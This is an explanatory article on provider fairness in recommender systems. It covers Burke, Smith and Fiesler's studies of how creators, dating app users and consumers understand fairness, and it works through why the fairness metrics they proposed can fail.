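# Designing fairness metrics with providers: Robin Burke, Jessie J. Smith and Casey Fiesler on recommender systems

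## What is provider fairness, and why ask providers about it?

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person, usually from a record of past behaviour. It picks the next video on YouTube, the songs in a Spotify playlist and the profiles on a dating app. The dominant method, collaborative filtering, looks for patterns in what large numbers of people have clicked, bought or rated, and needs no information about the items themselves. If people who bought a hammock often bought a sleeping bag too, the software suggests a sleeping bag to the next person who buys a hammock.

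A recommender system's consumers are the people who receive its recommendations, such as listeners, viewers or lenders. Its providers are the people whose content, items or profiles it recommends, such as musicians, video makers or people asking for loans. The same person can be both. For example, a dating app user is a consumer when swiping through profiles and a provider when the app shows their own profile to others. Provider fairness is about how the system treats people as providers, which is mostly a matter of exposure. Exposure means how often, how prominently and to whom the system shows what they offer.

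Much of the research on what providers think about fairness comes from the University of Colorado Boulder, where Robin Burke works on recommender systems and Casey Fiesler on technology ethics. They co-advised Jessie J. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), which combines five studies of consumers, providers, practitioners (the employees who build, measure or manage these systems) and fairness experts.

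### Fairness to whom?

Burke's workshop paper *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) distinguishes fairness to consumers from fairness to providers. Some systems raise questions of fairness to consumers only. A bank that recommends its own credit cards is the sole provider, so the concern is whether some groups of customers get worse offers than others. Other systems raise questions of fairness to providers. Burke's example is Kiva, a site whose members make small, interest-free loans to entrepreneurs around the world who have little access to capital. Burke saw no issue of fairness to the lenders, because they are more or less donors and get no direct benefit, but a borrower whose request nobody sees may go without a loan. Some systems need to be fair to both sides. A rental site should show minority tenants the same sort of properties as white tenants, and refer well-qualified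 tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones.

Other researchers adopted the scheme. *CPFair* (2022), a paper on re-ranking recommendations, sorts earlier methods into the same three classes. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) lists only a few studies that deal with both sides at once.

Burke pointed out early that providers are in a weaker position than consumers in one respect, because they can't go looking for recommendations. A consumer who dislikes a list can ask for another, but a provider has to wait until a suitable consumer turns up, which may happen rarely for a small firm with one specialised vacancy.

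Even when the right consumer does turn up, there is not much exposure to go round. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, describe places in a ranked list as rivalrous goods, meaning that one person's having them keeps everyone else out. Only one song can be first. Lists are short and people look mostly at the top, so first place is worth a good deal more than seventh. Suppose first place brings a song 100 plays and second place 50. Two equally suitable songs can't get equal treatment in any single list, but if the system swaps them for the next listener, each ends up with 150. For this reason researchers usually add up exposure over many lists before they judge whether it is fair. (Not always: a recruiter may fill a job from a single list, so that list may have to be fair by itself.)

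Ekstrand and colleagues review one rule for dividing exposure fairly, which makes it proportional to relevance. Under this rule, the total attention an item receives across all lists, divided by its total relevance to the people who received those lists, must be the same for every item. They point out that because the two totals are calculated separately, a system can pass by giving an item the right amount of exposure but showing it to the wrong people.

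In 2017, Burke proposed an auction in which each provider gets a budget of artificial currency and bids for the chance to appear when a consumer arrives. If there are p providers in a disadvantaged group, q others, and a total budget of B, each member of the disadvantaged group receives B/(2p) and everyone else receives B/(2q). With 1,000 units, ten disadvantaged providers and ninety others, the ten get 50 units each and the ninety get about 5.6 each, so both groups have equal purchasing power. Whether a group of ten should have as much purchasing power as a group of ninety is a question that arithmetic can't settle, and the two groups might well answer it differently.

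### From a goal to a number

Turning a wish to be fair into something a computer can check takes several steps. A fairness goal states in plain words what fair treatment should achieve. A fairness definition turns the goal into a condition the system must meet. A fairness metric is a number, computed from data, that measures how far the system meets the condition. A threshold is the value of that number at which somebody declares the system fair enough.

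Take a video platform whose goal is that creators should have a fair chance of finding an audience, whatever their ethnicity. Its staff might settle on this definition: posts by creators of different ethnic groups should, on average, reach the same share of the creators' followers. The metric is then the gap between the group averages. If posts from one group reach 40% of followers and posts from another reach 36%, the gap is four percentage points, and with a threshold of five the platform passes. (A creator who took part in the group's later focus groups proposed a 5% margin much like this one.)

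The metric leaves out much of the original goal. The goal was to find an audience, but the definition counts only people who already follow the creator. An average can also look acceptable when some creators reach almost nobody. The result depends on the threshold too, since a limit of three points would make the same platform unfair.

The issue here is what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea into research on algorithmic fairness. Its clearest example is the software American health systems use to find the patients who would gain most from extra care. Many of these programs use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. But people with poor access to care run up lower costs than equally sick people with good access,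 so a program could predict costs perfectly and still be wrong about need. In one such program that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients the software picked out were Black, although racial disparities in health would lead one to expect a high share.

Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree, which people have to argue for with several kinds of evidence. The evidence concerns whether a metric's numbers look plausible, whether they cover every important part of the concept, whether they agree with other measures that people have good reason to trust, and what happens once people act on them. The video platform's numbers would look passably plausible but would cover the concept badly. Smith's dissertation adds a warning about acting on the numbers, often known as Goodhart's law, that a good measure tends to become a bad one once decisions depend on it, as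 when teachers start to teach to the test.

Fairness poses a further difficulty because people disagree about the concept itself. Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. Two engineers who disagree about which metric to use may actually disagree about what fairness is. That dispute is about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to treat it that way, because putting it in mathematical form excludes the people the system is most likely to affect.

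It seems that researchers should ask providers about fairness, but on the whole they hadn't. In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have catalogued dozens of fairness metrics for recommendation and ranking. They know of none that was designed with the people who experience the unfairness. Two years earlier, Ekstrand and colleagues had complained that, apart from some recent interviews with musicians, there was little data on how providers see fairness.

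One objection to asking providers is that most people don't know how a recommender system works, so their advice may be of little use to engineers. The Colorado researchers encountered this objection early on, in a study of consumers. They answered that learning what people don't understand is useful because it shows a designer what needs explaining. That answer is good for writing explanations but weaker for designing a metric, where a mistaken belief about the software could end up in the measurement. Providers do know what happened to them and why it mattered, which is more relevant to the goal and the definition than to the formula.

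### What consumers made of provider fairness

The consumer study was *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), which Nasim Sonboli and Smith led jointly, with Burke and Fiesler among their co-authors. They interviewed 30 students in Boulder, 18 women and 12 men aged 18 to 32. Half were studying computing or a related field. The researchers first asked how the students thought recommender systems worked and what fairness might mean in one, then discussed Kiva with them.

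Kiva was a good case to use because the stakes are easy to grasp. It lists people who need money for things like food, water and medicine, and a borrower near the top is more likely to get a click and perhaps a loan. The interviewers asked each student to imagine being a lender on a version of Kiva that moved some borrowers up the list and others down for the sake of fairness, and asked how the site should tell lenders about this.

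Smith's dissertation describes three designs that the students considered. In one, the list changed without explanation. Another put a general notice at the top saying that some recommendations might differ because of fairness goals. The most detailed attached a note to each borrower the system had moved up, giving the reason. As an alternative to these explanations, the interviewers also offered a toggle that let the lender switch between purely personalised recommendations and "fair" ones.

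Most of the students said the site would have to tell them about a change like this. Several preferred a single general explanation, and one said a statement at the beginning would be enough. But many wanted to know more, such as why borrowers in a particular region were short of funds and what a loan there might achieve. Those who discussed notes on individual borrowers cared a great deal about the wording, which had to be short and simple enough for people who know nothing about algorithms.

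Some participants were uneasy about fairness-aware recommendation itself. One student called it "manipulative in some sort of way", and several wanted to choose between fairness and personalisation for themselves. In response, Sonboli and colleagues recommend that an explanation should define the system's fairness objective and give the motive for it, without pushing the consumer towards a decision, even a fair one. This last part is difficult, because people click on what is near the top of a list, so its order influences them even when the notice is worded neutrally. The toggle avoids this problem, but if most lenders switch fairness off, the borrowers it was supposed to help lose the benefit.

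Before the interviews turned to designs, the interviewers asked how recommendations could be unfair, and very few of the students had ever thought about providers. After a short discussion, many said that fairness to providers was important to them. "I don't think I've thought about it as much from a seller's perspective," said one, who added that people selling on Amazon or putting music on Spotify are probably at a disadvantage compared with those who are already big.

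The researchers chose the thirty students because they were easy to reach, and say that the results do not generalise to a wider population. A sample like this can show that a reaction exists and what reasons people give for it, but not how common it is among lenders on Kiva, let alone listeners on Spotify. The first half of the finding is still fairly solid. If very few of the thirty had thought about providers, then most of the fifteen computing students hadn't either, and more technical schooling would probably not have helped.

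The second half is less certain. People tend to agree with an interviewer in person, and few would want to seem indifferent to poor borrowers on a charitable site. Sonboli and colleagues raise both points, and add that consumers might care less where providers have less to lose, as with food delivery. The interviewers had also defined provider fairness for the students, as showing more of the items that the system tends not to recommend. The students were therefore warming to the researchers' version of provider fairness, in which providers had not yet had a say.

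### Starting from what people value

In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) observe that research has judged recommender systems almost entirely by the consumer's experience, and that researchers have generally designed fairness metrics without consulting anyone. They argue that evaluation has to start from what each group of stakeholders values. Besides consumers and providers, these stakeholders include the company that operates the system, songwriters who earn royalties when someone else's recording is played, and children who receive the books that a system recommended to their teacher.

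They propose first identifying the stakeholders and finding out what they value through interviews, focus groups or co-design, in which stakeholders help make decisions as well as giving opinions. The next step is to turn these values into goals specific to the application, and only then to choose or invent metrics. Stakeholders next look at the computed results and judge whether these reflect their goals and distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, which in effect makes them judges of the metrics' construct validity. Finally, if the operator needs a single overall verdict, it must decide how to weigh the metrics against each other.

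They give the example of a musician who wants to build an audience. The audience is everyone who plays the artist's tracks more than a set number of times in, say, a month. The score is the number of people outside that audience who listened to the end of a song by the artist that the system recommended to them, divided by the size of the audience. An artist with 2,000 fans and 100 new listeners scores 0.05. For an artist who is just starting out, a low score is a sign that the system is doing little to introduce the music to new people, but a star whom everyone has heard of can ignore it. A platform could also compare scores across kinds of artist to see whether some find it easier than others to build an audience.

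This metric is more carefully thought out than a count of plays, because it separates reaching new people from playing songs to existing fans. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that it is speculative. They invented both the musician and the metric, so stakeholders have not checked it, as they ask for every metric. For the 2024 focus groups, Smith and colleagues had started with thirteen actual providers and no metric.

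## What did creators and dating app users find unfair, and what did they want instead?

Smith and colleagues held four focus groups on Zoom, two with content creators and two with dating app users. Each lasted 90 minutes and had three or four participants, since trial runs had shown that everyone could take an active part at that size. Participants received $30. The researchers chose groups over one-to-one interviews so that participants could develop ideas together and to see where providers' interests clash.

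The six creators included a history educator, an animator, an illustrator and a man who makes art with AI. Two had fewer than 500 followers and two had more than 10,000. The seven dating app users were between 20 and 30, and all used Tinder along with Hinge, Bumble or both. Everyone was also a consumer on these platforms, so the researchers asked them to answer as providers, with their own posts or profile in mind.

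Every session had the same four activities, and in each one participants wrote ideas individually in a shared document and then discussed them. They began with their experience of recommender systems and how they thought the algorithms worked. Next they described times when a platform had treated them fairly or unfairly, while the researchers compiled a list of concerns. Each group then picked a platform everyone knew, such as Instagram or Hinge, and used the list to write fairness goals and a short fairness definition. Finally, they tried to turn a goal into a metric.

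The researchers decided not to give participants a definition of fairness, so two people who both called something unfair may not have meant the same thing. But the complaints were the participants' own, which avoided a weakness of the Kiva interviews.

Afterwards, Smith labelled each passage in the transcripts and written notes by topic, adding new labels as she needed them. She then discussed the labels with Satwani and Fiesler until they agreed on the main themes. This method, called thematic analysis, relies on the researcher's interpretation, and Smith acknowledges in her dissertation that someone else might find different themes in the same material.

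### Too little exposure, or the wrong kind

Participants had many complaints, even though most were unsure how the recommender systems worked and several struggled with the word "fair". One creator found it "hard to say what is unfair, just what feels unfair".

The creators mostly complained of too little exposure. An artist with under 1,000 followers who posts about sewing had often seen large accounts go viral with the same sort of posts that small accounts were making. The AI artist gained one or two followers a day and didn't expect to catch up with people who do similar work and have tens of thousands. Even the history educator, who had more than 10,000 followers, thought Instagram was suppressing everybody and had lost interest in still images when it turned to Reels, its short videos.

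Platforms had removed posts by two creators as "too sexual", although one of them said she had been dancing fully clothed. The other, the illustrator, also lost a post that opposed blaming victims of sexual assault, and did not know why. The dancer said she had lost opportunities through suppression that came without warning. Duffy and Meisner point out in *Platform governance at the margins* that a creator's chances of making money from an audience or attracting brands are directly related to views, likes and shares, and that creators widely see invisibility as a threat.

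The dating app users complained more about the wrong people seeing them. A woman who wanted to meet women kept getting likes from men, whom she would always turn down, and felt that this wasted their time as well as hers. A nonbinary participant got likes from men even after switching men off in Hinge's settings. The participant suspected that the app had classified them by their feminine appearance in photos, even though it offers a third gender option. One man received a racist message from someone who didn't match the preferences he had given the app. Another woman came to feel that the platform wasn't a safe space after people outside her preferences ignored her or talked down to her.

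Some of these accounts are better evidence about the software than others. A dating app user who gets a like from a man knows that the app showed him the profile, but not why. A creator whose post disappears after a complaint about its content knows that the platform removed it. But a creator whose posts reach few people can only guess whether the cause is suppression, strong competition or lack of interest, because only the platform has the figures needed to find out.

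### When more exposure is less fair

Smith and colleagues conclude that more exposure can make a recommender system less fair, though researchers sometimes treat it as a guarantee of fairness. Suppose a dating app shows a woman who wants to meet women to 200 people one week, 150 of them women. The next week it shows her to 400 people, 160 of them women. Counting views alone would make this look like a great improvement because her exposure has doubled, but only ten more women see her, while the number of men who see her has risen from 50 to 240.

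The problem extends beyond dating apps. Smith and colleagues cite Michael Ann DeVito's finding that trans creators on TikTok wanted the algorithm to stop showing their videos to transphobic users, because that exposure could lead to hate speech. But these creators still needed an audience. According to a summary of DeVito's work in *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025), transfeminine creators knew that promotion by the algorithm brought them both opportunities and a greater risk of attack. They developed what DeVito calls algorithmic trapdoors, which are strategies for reducing that risk.

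The same paper describes anti-trans users who falsely report queer videos as inappropriate in order to train TikTok's recommendation algorithm against them. If the tactic works, creators whose videos reach hostile viewers may end up with too little exposure to friendly ones.

Other creators may put up with abuse to be seen. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) examines how creators deal with hateful comments under their posts. Its hypotheses are that creators expect the most visibility from replying to such comments, less from ignoring them and the least from deleting them. A creator who believes this has a reason to leave the abuse up, and a platform that counted only views would miss the problem.

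One convincing case is enough to show that more exposure can be less fair. The contrast between creators and dating app users is less certain, because only one of the seven dating app users was a man. A group of men might well have complained that hardly anyone saw their profiles.

### Equal exposure on different terms

Both groups asked for equal exposure and transparency, but they had different ideas of what equal exposure meant.

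The dancer defined fairness as equal opportunity for all users. The sewing artist wanted platforms to stop suppressing women who show skin, creators who aren't cisgender and, more broadly, anyone who isn't a white man. She also objected to rewarding people for posting every day or for already having high views. For several creators, fairness meant that good work should be visible whoever made it, though the creators weren't asking for every post to get the same exposure. The sewing artist and the animator also wanted posts to go first to a creator's followers, who have already shown an interest.

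Some musicians take a similar view of quality. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023), in *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, interviewed 17 musicians living in the Netherlands. Most wanted streaming platforms to give more prominence to newcomers and less popular artists, but some added that not all music is worth recommending. One said, "A lot of it is simply... bad," and wondered how Spotify was supposed to choose.

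Smith and colleagues regard measuring quality as an open problem. Views and likes are the obvious proxies, but they depend on past exposure, so a system that relied on them would favour the accounts that small creators complain about. A Spanish singer-songwriter described this cycle to Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), who interviewed nine musicians for *What is fair?*. She said that if a platform doesn't recommend music that few people have listened to, the artist is stuck until someone pays for promotion.

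Five of the seven dating app users said that everyone should have an equal chance of appearing to prospective dates, whatever their identity or preferences. The users did not ask for quality to count, probably because judging a profile's quality comes close to judging a person's attractiveness. Smith and colleagues mention an existing concern that apps may favour people they rate as attractive over more compatible matches, which could reinforce racial prejudice in dating.

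They disagreed more about whom an app should show them to. One woman wanted it to resemble a utopian version of the outside world, in which everybody meets all sorts of people. Others wanted the app to follow their settings. Another woman wanted it to use only what people had explicitly told it, without inferring their tastes from past swipes, although she still wanted to see a variety of people within those limits. Excluding past swipes is a big request, since recommender systems usually work from a record of past behaviour.

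The woman who kept hearing from men wrote a definition of fairness in which all profiles have equal visibility within the groups that each person wants to be seen by. By that standard, the extra 190 men in the example above would not make the app fairer, and the app would have to find out how many of the women she hopes to meet had seen her profile.

Many musicians also want a say in who receives their work, mostly to find likely fans. One of Dinnissen and Bauer's interviewees would recommend his songs to people who listen to a similar band that was about to play in the Netherlands. A Uruguayan musician in the study by Ferraro and colleagues had a complaint closer to those of the dating app users. An automatic "radio" based on his band mixed its songs with music by artists whose ideology he rejects. He felt this undermined the public image the band had worked to create.

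### Transparency as a check

Creators wanted platforms to explain why they remove posts, what makes a post successful and when the algorithm changes. Dating app users wanted to know why an app showed them certain people and how it chose who saw their profile.

Smith and colleagues doubt that the demand for transparency is strictly a matter of fairness. Fairness concerns how a system distributes benefits, and people can demand transparency without saying who should get what. If a dating app fully explained that it shows attractive people first, the order would be no fairer. Transparency lets people check that a system is behaving as they expect. In their earlier survey, Ekstrand and colleagues also list it as a separate concern, alongside accountability, safety and privacy.

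The nonbinary participant said that a glimpse of how things work would do a lot to make an app "seem more fair. Even if it isn't." A platform could exploit this by publishing explanations without changing its rankings, and its users might well report that it had become fairer. Still, the explanations would help creators who can't tell whether a platform is suppressing their work or audiences aren't interested in it.

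The value of explaining recommendations to providers depends on what they can do with the explanation. Many of the musicians in Dinnissen and Bauer's study wanted to know more about why the system recommends their music, so that they could respond. One thought that knowing wouldn't help as long as artists have no influence over the recommendations. Another worried that knowing would lead him to make the music listeners like instead of the music he likes himself.

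### What thirteen people can show

Twelve of the thirteen participants described themselves as white, some of them alongside another identity, and nine were women. The researchers recruited volunteers through open calls on social media and through Slack channels that included personal networks, so some participants may have shared social circles with the researchers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably misses kinds of unfairness that other groups experience.

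Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Black women and non-binary people who make TikTok videos for *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*. These creators felt that the algorithm limited them to a few narrow ideas of what a Black creator should be. Someone in that position could get plenty of exposure and still find the system unfair, because the exposure would depend on fitting those ideas. The closest complaint in the 2024 focus groups was the nonbinary participant's suspicion that Hinge had classed them by their looks.

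Answers can also vary by country. All nine musicians in the 2021 study, who were interviewed in Spanish, wanted platforms to promote music by women until there was a gender balance. When Dinnissen and Bauer asked 17 musicians in the Netherlands similar questions, nine were clearly in favour, and most of the others thought an artist's gender should not affect recommendations.

Like the Kiva interviews, the focus groups can't show how common a view is. Smith also suspects that participants were reluctant to disagree with strangers on a video call, although the illustrator and the AI artist did argue over whether platforms should allow AI-generated art at all. People may also ask for things in a discussion that they don't value in practice. For example, a dater who calls for variety may keep swiping right on the same type of person.

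The groups also met only once, which limits how much influence the participants could have. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025), which Burke co-wrote, describes a four-level scale of participation. At the lowest level, consultation, designers informally ask people for their opinions. Involvement gives people a more substantial part in decisions, and participation lets them guide the design process and even set its agenda. At the highest level, co-production, they have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes. Co-design typically reaches the third level, participation.

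The paper repeats a criticism of recent AI projects that hold a single workshop or focus group to get feedback on something the designers have already made. Such projects reach only the level of involvement. Focus groups can be useful for consultation early on, when a team is learning what people need, but Ekstrand and colleagues want those people to stay and share in designing and evaluating the system.

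They do not say where the 2024 study belongs on the scale, but involvement seems about right. The participants wrote their own goals, definitions and metrics rather than just commenting on someone else's design, but the researchers set the agenda and interpreted the results. Smith says she has yet to try the approach in practice, so the participants had no decision about a working system to share in. Six of the thirteen said users should help design the fairness metrics for the platforms they use.

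## What metrics did providers design, and would they work?

In the last activity of each focus group, participants invented fairness metrics. They wrote down what data a metric would need, which groups to compare, and how they would know the platform had become fair enough. Smith and colleagues did not calculate any of these metrics from real data or test them on a platform, so for now the way to judge them is to think through hypothetical cases.

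| Proposed by | What it measures | Data it needs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dancer | Average exposure of creators in each demographic group | Creators' demographic details and exposure | Averages within 5% of each other |
| The animator | Share of a person's feed that comes from small accounts | Follower counts and the contents of feeds | None reported |
| The woman who kept hearing from men | Number of "categorically incompatible" profiles the app shows a user | Users' settings and a log of profiles shown | None reported |
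| The man who received a racist message | Share of a profile's intended audience that sees it | Users' settings and a log of who saw whom | At least 50 to 60% |
| The woman who wanted apps to ignore past swipes | Diversity of recommended profiles, within stated preferences | Profile details and recommendation lists | At least 50% |
| The woman who wanted a utopian app | "Hotness": whether the app favours much-liked or conventionally attractive profiles | Likes, rankings and some rating of looks | None reported |
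| Two dating app users | Transparency: how much the app tells users about compatibility, or about how it sorts and matches profiles | A compatibility questionnaire, or a list of the app's mechanisms | The app shares all of it |

### What the metrics leave open

The participants described their metrics in words, so any formula for them is a reconstruction. The dancer's might look like this:

gap = | average exposure in group A − average exposure in group B |

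By her metric, the platform is fair if the gap in exposure between groups is no more than 5%. Exposure could mean the share of a creator's followers who see a post, or the share of all users who do. Hardly any creator on a large platform reaches even 1% of its users, so under the second definition the gap would nearly always be under five percentage points, however the platform treated the groups. It is also unclear whether she meant percentage points or a relative difference. If one group's posts reach 6% of followers and another's reach 3%, the gap is only three percentage points, but the first group gets twice the exposure.

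The platform would also need to know who belongs to which group. The history educator, who wanted exposure to depend on quality alone, listed race, culture, language, gender identity and personal aesthetics as data to collect. Many creators might not want to share this information, and some companies don't ask for it. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, has no record of its users' ethnicity, according to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025).

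The animator's metric needs no demographic data, but somebody has to decide how few followers make an account small and how much of a feed small accounts should fill. A single popular small account could fill that whole share. The sewing artist proposed a more precise version that compares the exposure certain content gets when small accounts post it with the exposure it gets when large accounts do. This matches her complaint that big creators go viral with the same posts, but it requires a way to decide when two posts count as the same.

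Two of the dating metrics deal with the wrong audience from opposite ends, and both are easy to reconstruct:

incompatible share = incompatible profiles shown ÷ all profiles shown

reach = members of the intended audience who saw the profile ÷ everyone in the intended audience

The first metric is a share because a plain count would rise whenever someone spent longer swiping. Its inventor worded it to measure the profiles a user receives, but her complaint was about men receiving hers. The metric covers that complaint only if "incompatible" accounts for both people's wishes, so that showing her profile to a man counts as a mistake in his list. Someone must also decide which preferences can make a mismatch categorical. Gender clearly can, but it is less clear whether an age limit or a dislike of smokers should.

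Reach instead measures the share of people fitting a user's settings who are shown her profile. If 1,000 women fit her settings and the app shows her profile to 550 of them, it passes at 55%, even if it also shows her profile to 2,000 men. The two metrics would work better together. The threshold for reach may also be impossible to meet on a large app. In a city where 10,000 women are looking for women, each profile would have to reach at least half of them, so each woman would have to look at 5,000 profiles on average. Breeze shows people only a handful a day, and at five a day, that would take nearly three years.

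The diversity metric sets a threshold but doesn't specify how to measure diversity. Suppose an app recommends ten people, six of them white and four Black. If diversity means the chance that two profiles picked at random differ in race, the list scores 53% and passes. If it means the share of profiles outside the largest group, the same list scores 40% and fails. The metric's inventor also wanted it to cover several visible features at once, which would require deciding how to weight them.

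To check that an app isn't favouring attractive people, the hotness metric would need a record of who is attractive, which is information its inventor didn't want the app to act on. Likes could be used instead, but they are linked to past exposure, just as likes on creators' posts are.

The transparency metrics are closer to a checklist. Under one of them, an app is fair once it has shown users every mechanism it uses to sort and match profiles. This is feasible if the app follows written rules, but harder if its software learns its own. Breeze told the Dutch equality body that it did not know exactly how its algorithm calculated the chance of a match.

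### Fair on average

Even with every term defined, the dancer's metric would miss some serious unfairness. For example, a platform might have two groups of ten creators. In group A, each creator's posts reach 10% of their followers. In group B, one creator's posts reach 60% and the other nine creators' posts reach 4% each. The group averages are 10% and 9.6%, so the platform would pass easily, even though nine of the ten creators in group B get less than half the exposure of anyone in group A.

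Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, found the same pattern in real data. They compared fairness between groups with fairness between individuals when language models recommended films, jobs and music. One of their measures was the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. For the film recommender with the best results, it was 0.13 between groups and about 0.7 between individuals. They measured how good the recommendations were for consumers, not exposure for providers, but the arithmetic is the same. In the example above, the index is 0.01 between the two groups and 0.39 among the twenty creators.

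Comparing the groups' medians, which are 10% and 4%, would catch this case, and publishing the spread within each group would catch more cases.

The rule can also indicate unfairness where there is none. In *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (2024), an earlier draft of their article on Breeze, de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a minority whose members usually find a partner after one date and then leave the app. The app shows them less often than members of a minority who like to date around, but it has harmed neither group. One remedy is to compare only people who are equally active, but each added condition like this splits users into smaller groups, which makes the statistics less reliable.

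### When the metric becomes the target

The nonbinary participant worried that a platform could meet its threshold by becoming so inhospitable to a group that everyone in it left.

Suppose an app with 100 users promises that profiles will reach at least 50% of their intended audience on average. Sixty users belong to a group whose profiles reach 10%, and the other 40 users' profiles reach 60%. The average is 30%, so the app fails. If the 60 give up and leave, and the others' reach stays the same, the average rises to 60% and the app passes, although nobody's reach has improved. Checking each profile separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because all 40 remaining profiles pass. The app would have to report how many people in each group had left, or keep those who left in the calculation.

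This could happen without bad intent. In their 2022 survey, Ekstrand and colleagues describe research on predictive typing in which algorithms gave more and more weight to the dominant groups of users as they lost users from under-represented groups.

Smith and colleagues connect such worries with Goodhart's law, the tendency of good measures to become unreliable once they become targets. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Average reach is a reasonable sign of how an app treats people as long as nobody is trying to raise it. Once a team's success depends on average reach, the team has a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which may do nothing for the people the metric was supposed to describe.

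The woman who kept hearing from men feared that developers would treat the metric as the final step and stop putting resources into experiences of unfairness that numbers don't capture. The nonbinary participant thought platforms might pursue a good score for public relations. Another dating app user said that proving fairness empirically "seems like an impossible task". Smith largely agrees, arguing in her dissertation that nobody can fully achieve or ensure fairness and that practitioners have to look for satisfactory rather than perfect results.

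Participants also doubted their own thresholds, which one called "arbitrary numbers". Nothing in the study explains why the margin for creators should be 5% rather than 3% or 10%. This seems a weaker objection to measuring fairness than Goodhart's law, because a metric can be useful without a threshold. If the reach of trans users' profiles halved in a month, the app's developers would have good reason to investigate, whatever the threshold was. But a company deciding whether to release a system needs some threshold, and someone who is responsible for it.

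### Why quality is hard to measure

The history educator and the AI artist both designed metrics based on quality. The history educator would have called a platform unfair if small creators who made good work got very few views. To apply this test, the platform has to know which work is good.

Methods for ranking items fairly usually avoid the problem by using relevance, often estimated from clicks. In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) question this because relevance scores were developed to order results usefully for the person searching, not to work out what a provider deserves. They propose five conditions that a score should satisfy before it is used to allocate exposure: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. In their simulations, scores based on clicks could fail the last two.

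The reason is that people click only on what they see. Suppose everyone looks at the first post in a feed, one person in 100 looks at the fiftieth, and one in ten of those who look at either post clicks on it. After 1,000 visits, the first post has 100 clicks and the fiftieth has one. The platform can correct for this by dividing clicks by the estimated number of looks, which gives 10% for both. But the second estimate rests on only ten looks, so one click more or less would change it to 20% or 0%. The platform can't calculate a rate for a post that nobody has seen, so a small creator's best work may have no quality score.

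Smith and colleagues mention expected exposure as an attempt to tie exposure to quality. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues developed it for information retrieval, the field behind search engines, in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020). Their principle is that equally relevant items should get equal exposure on average across repeats of the same request. A fixed ranking can't achieve this, so the system has to vary the order.

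To measure how well it does so, they add up the squared differences between the exposure each item gets and the exposure it should get:

loss = sum over all items of (actual exposure − target exposure)²

For example, a system might rank two equally good posts and one poor one, where first place gets 1 unit of attention, second place 0.5 and third place 0.25. Ideally, the good posts share the top two places equally, so their target is 0.75 units each and the poor post's is 0.25. Always using the same order, with the good posts on top, gives a loss of 0.125. Shuffling all three at random gives each post an average of about 0.58 units and a higher loss of 0.167. Alternating only the two good posts reduces the loss to zero.

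This is close to what the creators asked for, but the method starts from relevance scores, so it still depends on those scores measuring quality correctly.

It also has practical drawbacks, which Ekstrand and colleagues describe. Search engines get the same query many times, but each person's recommendations are more or less unique, so there is no repeated request to average over. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) adapts the idea by calculating the expected exposure of every item to every user. The loss also has no natural scale. A creator can picture a five-point gap in reach, but a loss of 0.125 means little except in comparison with another system on the same data. And if the platform adds up exposure by group before checking it against the target, a group can receive its full share through its least relevant items while its most relevant ones stay hidden.

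### Providers against providers

Better measurement would not have settled the argument between the illustrator and the AI artist. The illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, which she regarded as theft. It drew on the work of people she knew, and they were telling her that their view counts were falling. The AI artist would have found a ban, or a quiet reduction in exposure, unfair. Smith and colleagues conclude that the platform could not satisfy both.

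An exposure metric addresses only part of this dispute. It could show whether illustrators were losing views as AI art spread, but not whether anyone had the right to use their work. The dancer's metric would register a ban only if AI artists were a demographic group. Someone has to decide which work deserves a place on the platform before measuring exposure.

The dating app users were torn between diverse recommendations and safety. The woman who proposed the diversity metric pointed out that dating apps had matched trans people with transphobic people who then abused them. The one who wanted a utopian app with "explosive diversity" admitted that this assumes "all people are kind and respectful and accepting". Another participant thought apps should not perpetuate discrimination but could still serve people who want to date within a group, as Minder does for Muslims. One wondered whether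 dating was inherently unfair and whether people really wanted apps to make it "too fair". They agreed that the trade-off was inevitable and did not know how to resolve it.

Smith and colleagues describe the two goals as directly opposed, which seems slightly too strong. The diversity metric applies only within a user's stated preferences, so an app could follow someone's settings for gender and age and still recommend people of many backgrounds. The conflict remains when a user's settings exclude people by race, or when a hostile person fits the settings.

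### Should an app ever override preferences?

Smith and colleagues raise the argument that dating apps may sometimes have a duty to disobey users' stated preferences, because these can reflect and amplify discrimination in society. They cite *Debiasing Desire* (2018) for this, but in that paper Hutson, Taft and colleagues take the milder position that design can change patterns of discrimination "without overriding users' decisional autonomy".

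Their case rests partly on the influence that apps already have over what people want. Lefkowitz (2018), in *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends*, summarises some of the evidence. When OkCupid told users that they were highly compatible with people its algorithm considered bad matches, the pairs were more likely to get on. Coffee Meets Bagel showed people only members of their own race even when they had said they had no preference. Among other changes, the researchers recommend letting people describe themselves in terms other than race and writing algorithms that don't discriminate. In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos report an experiment on a simulated dating site in which swiping and match scores led people to make racially biased choices even when they said they had not considered race.

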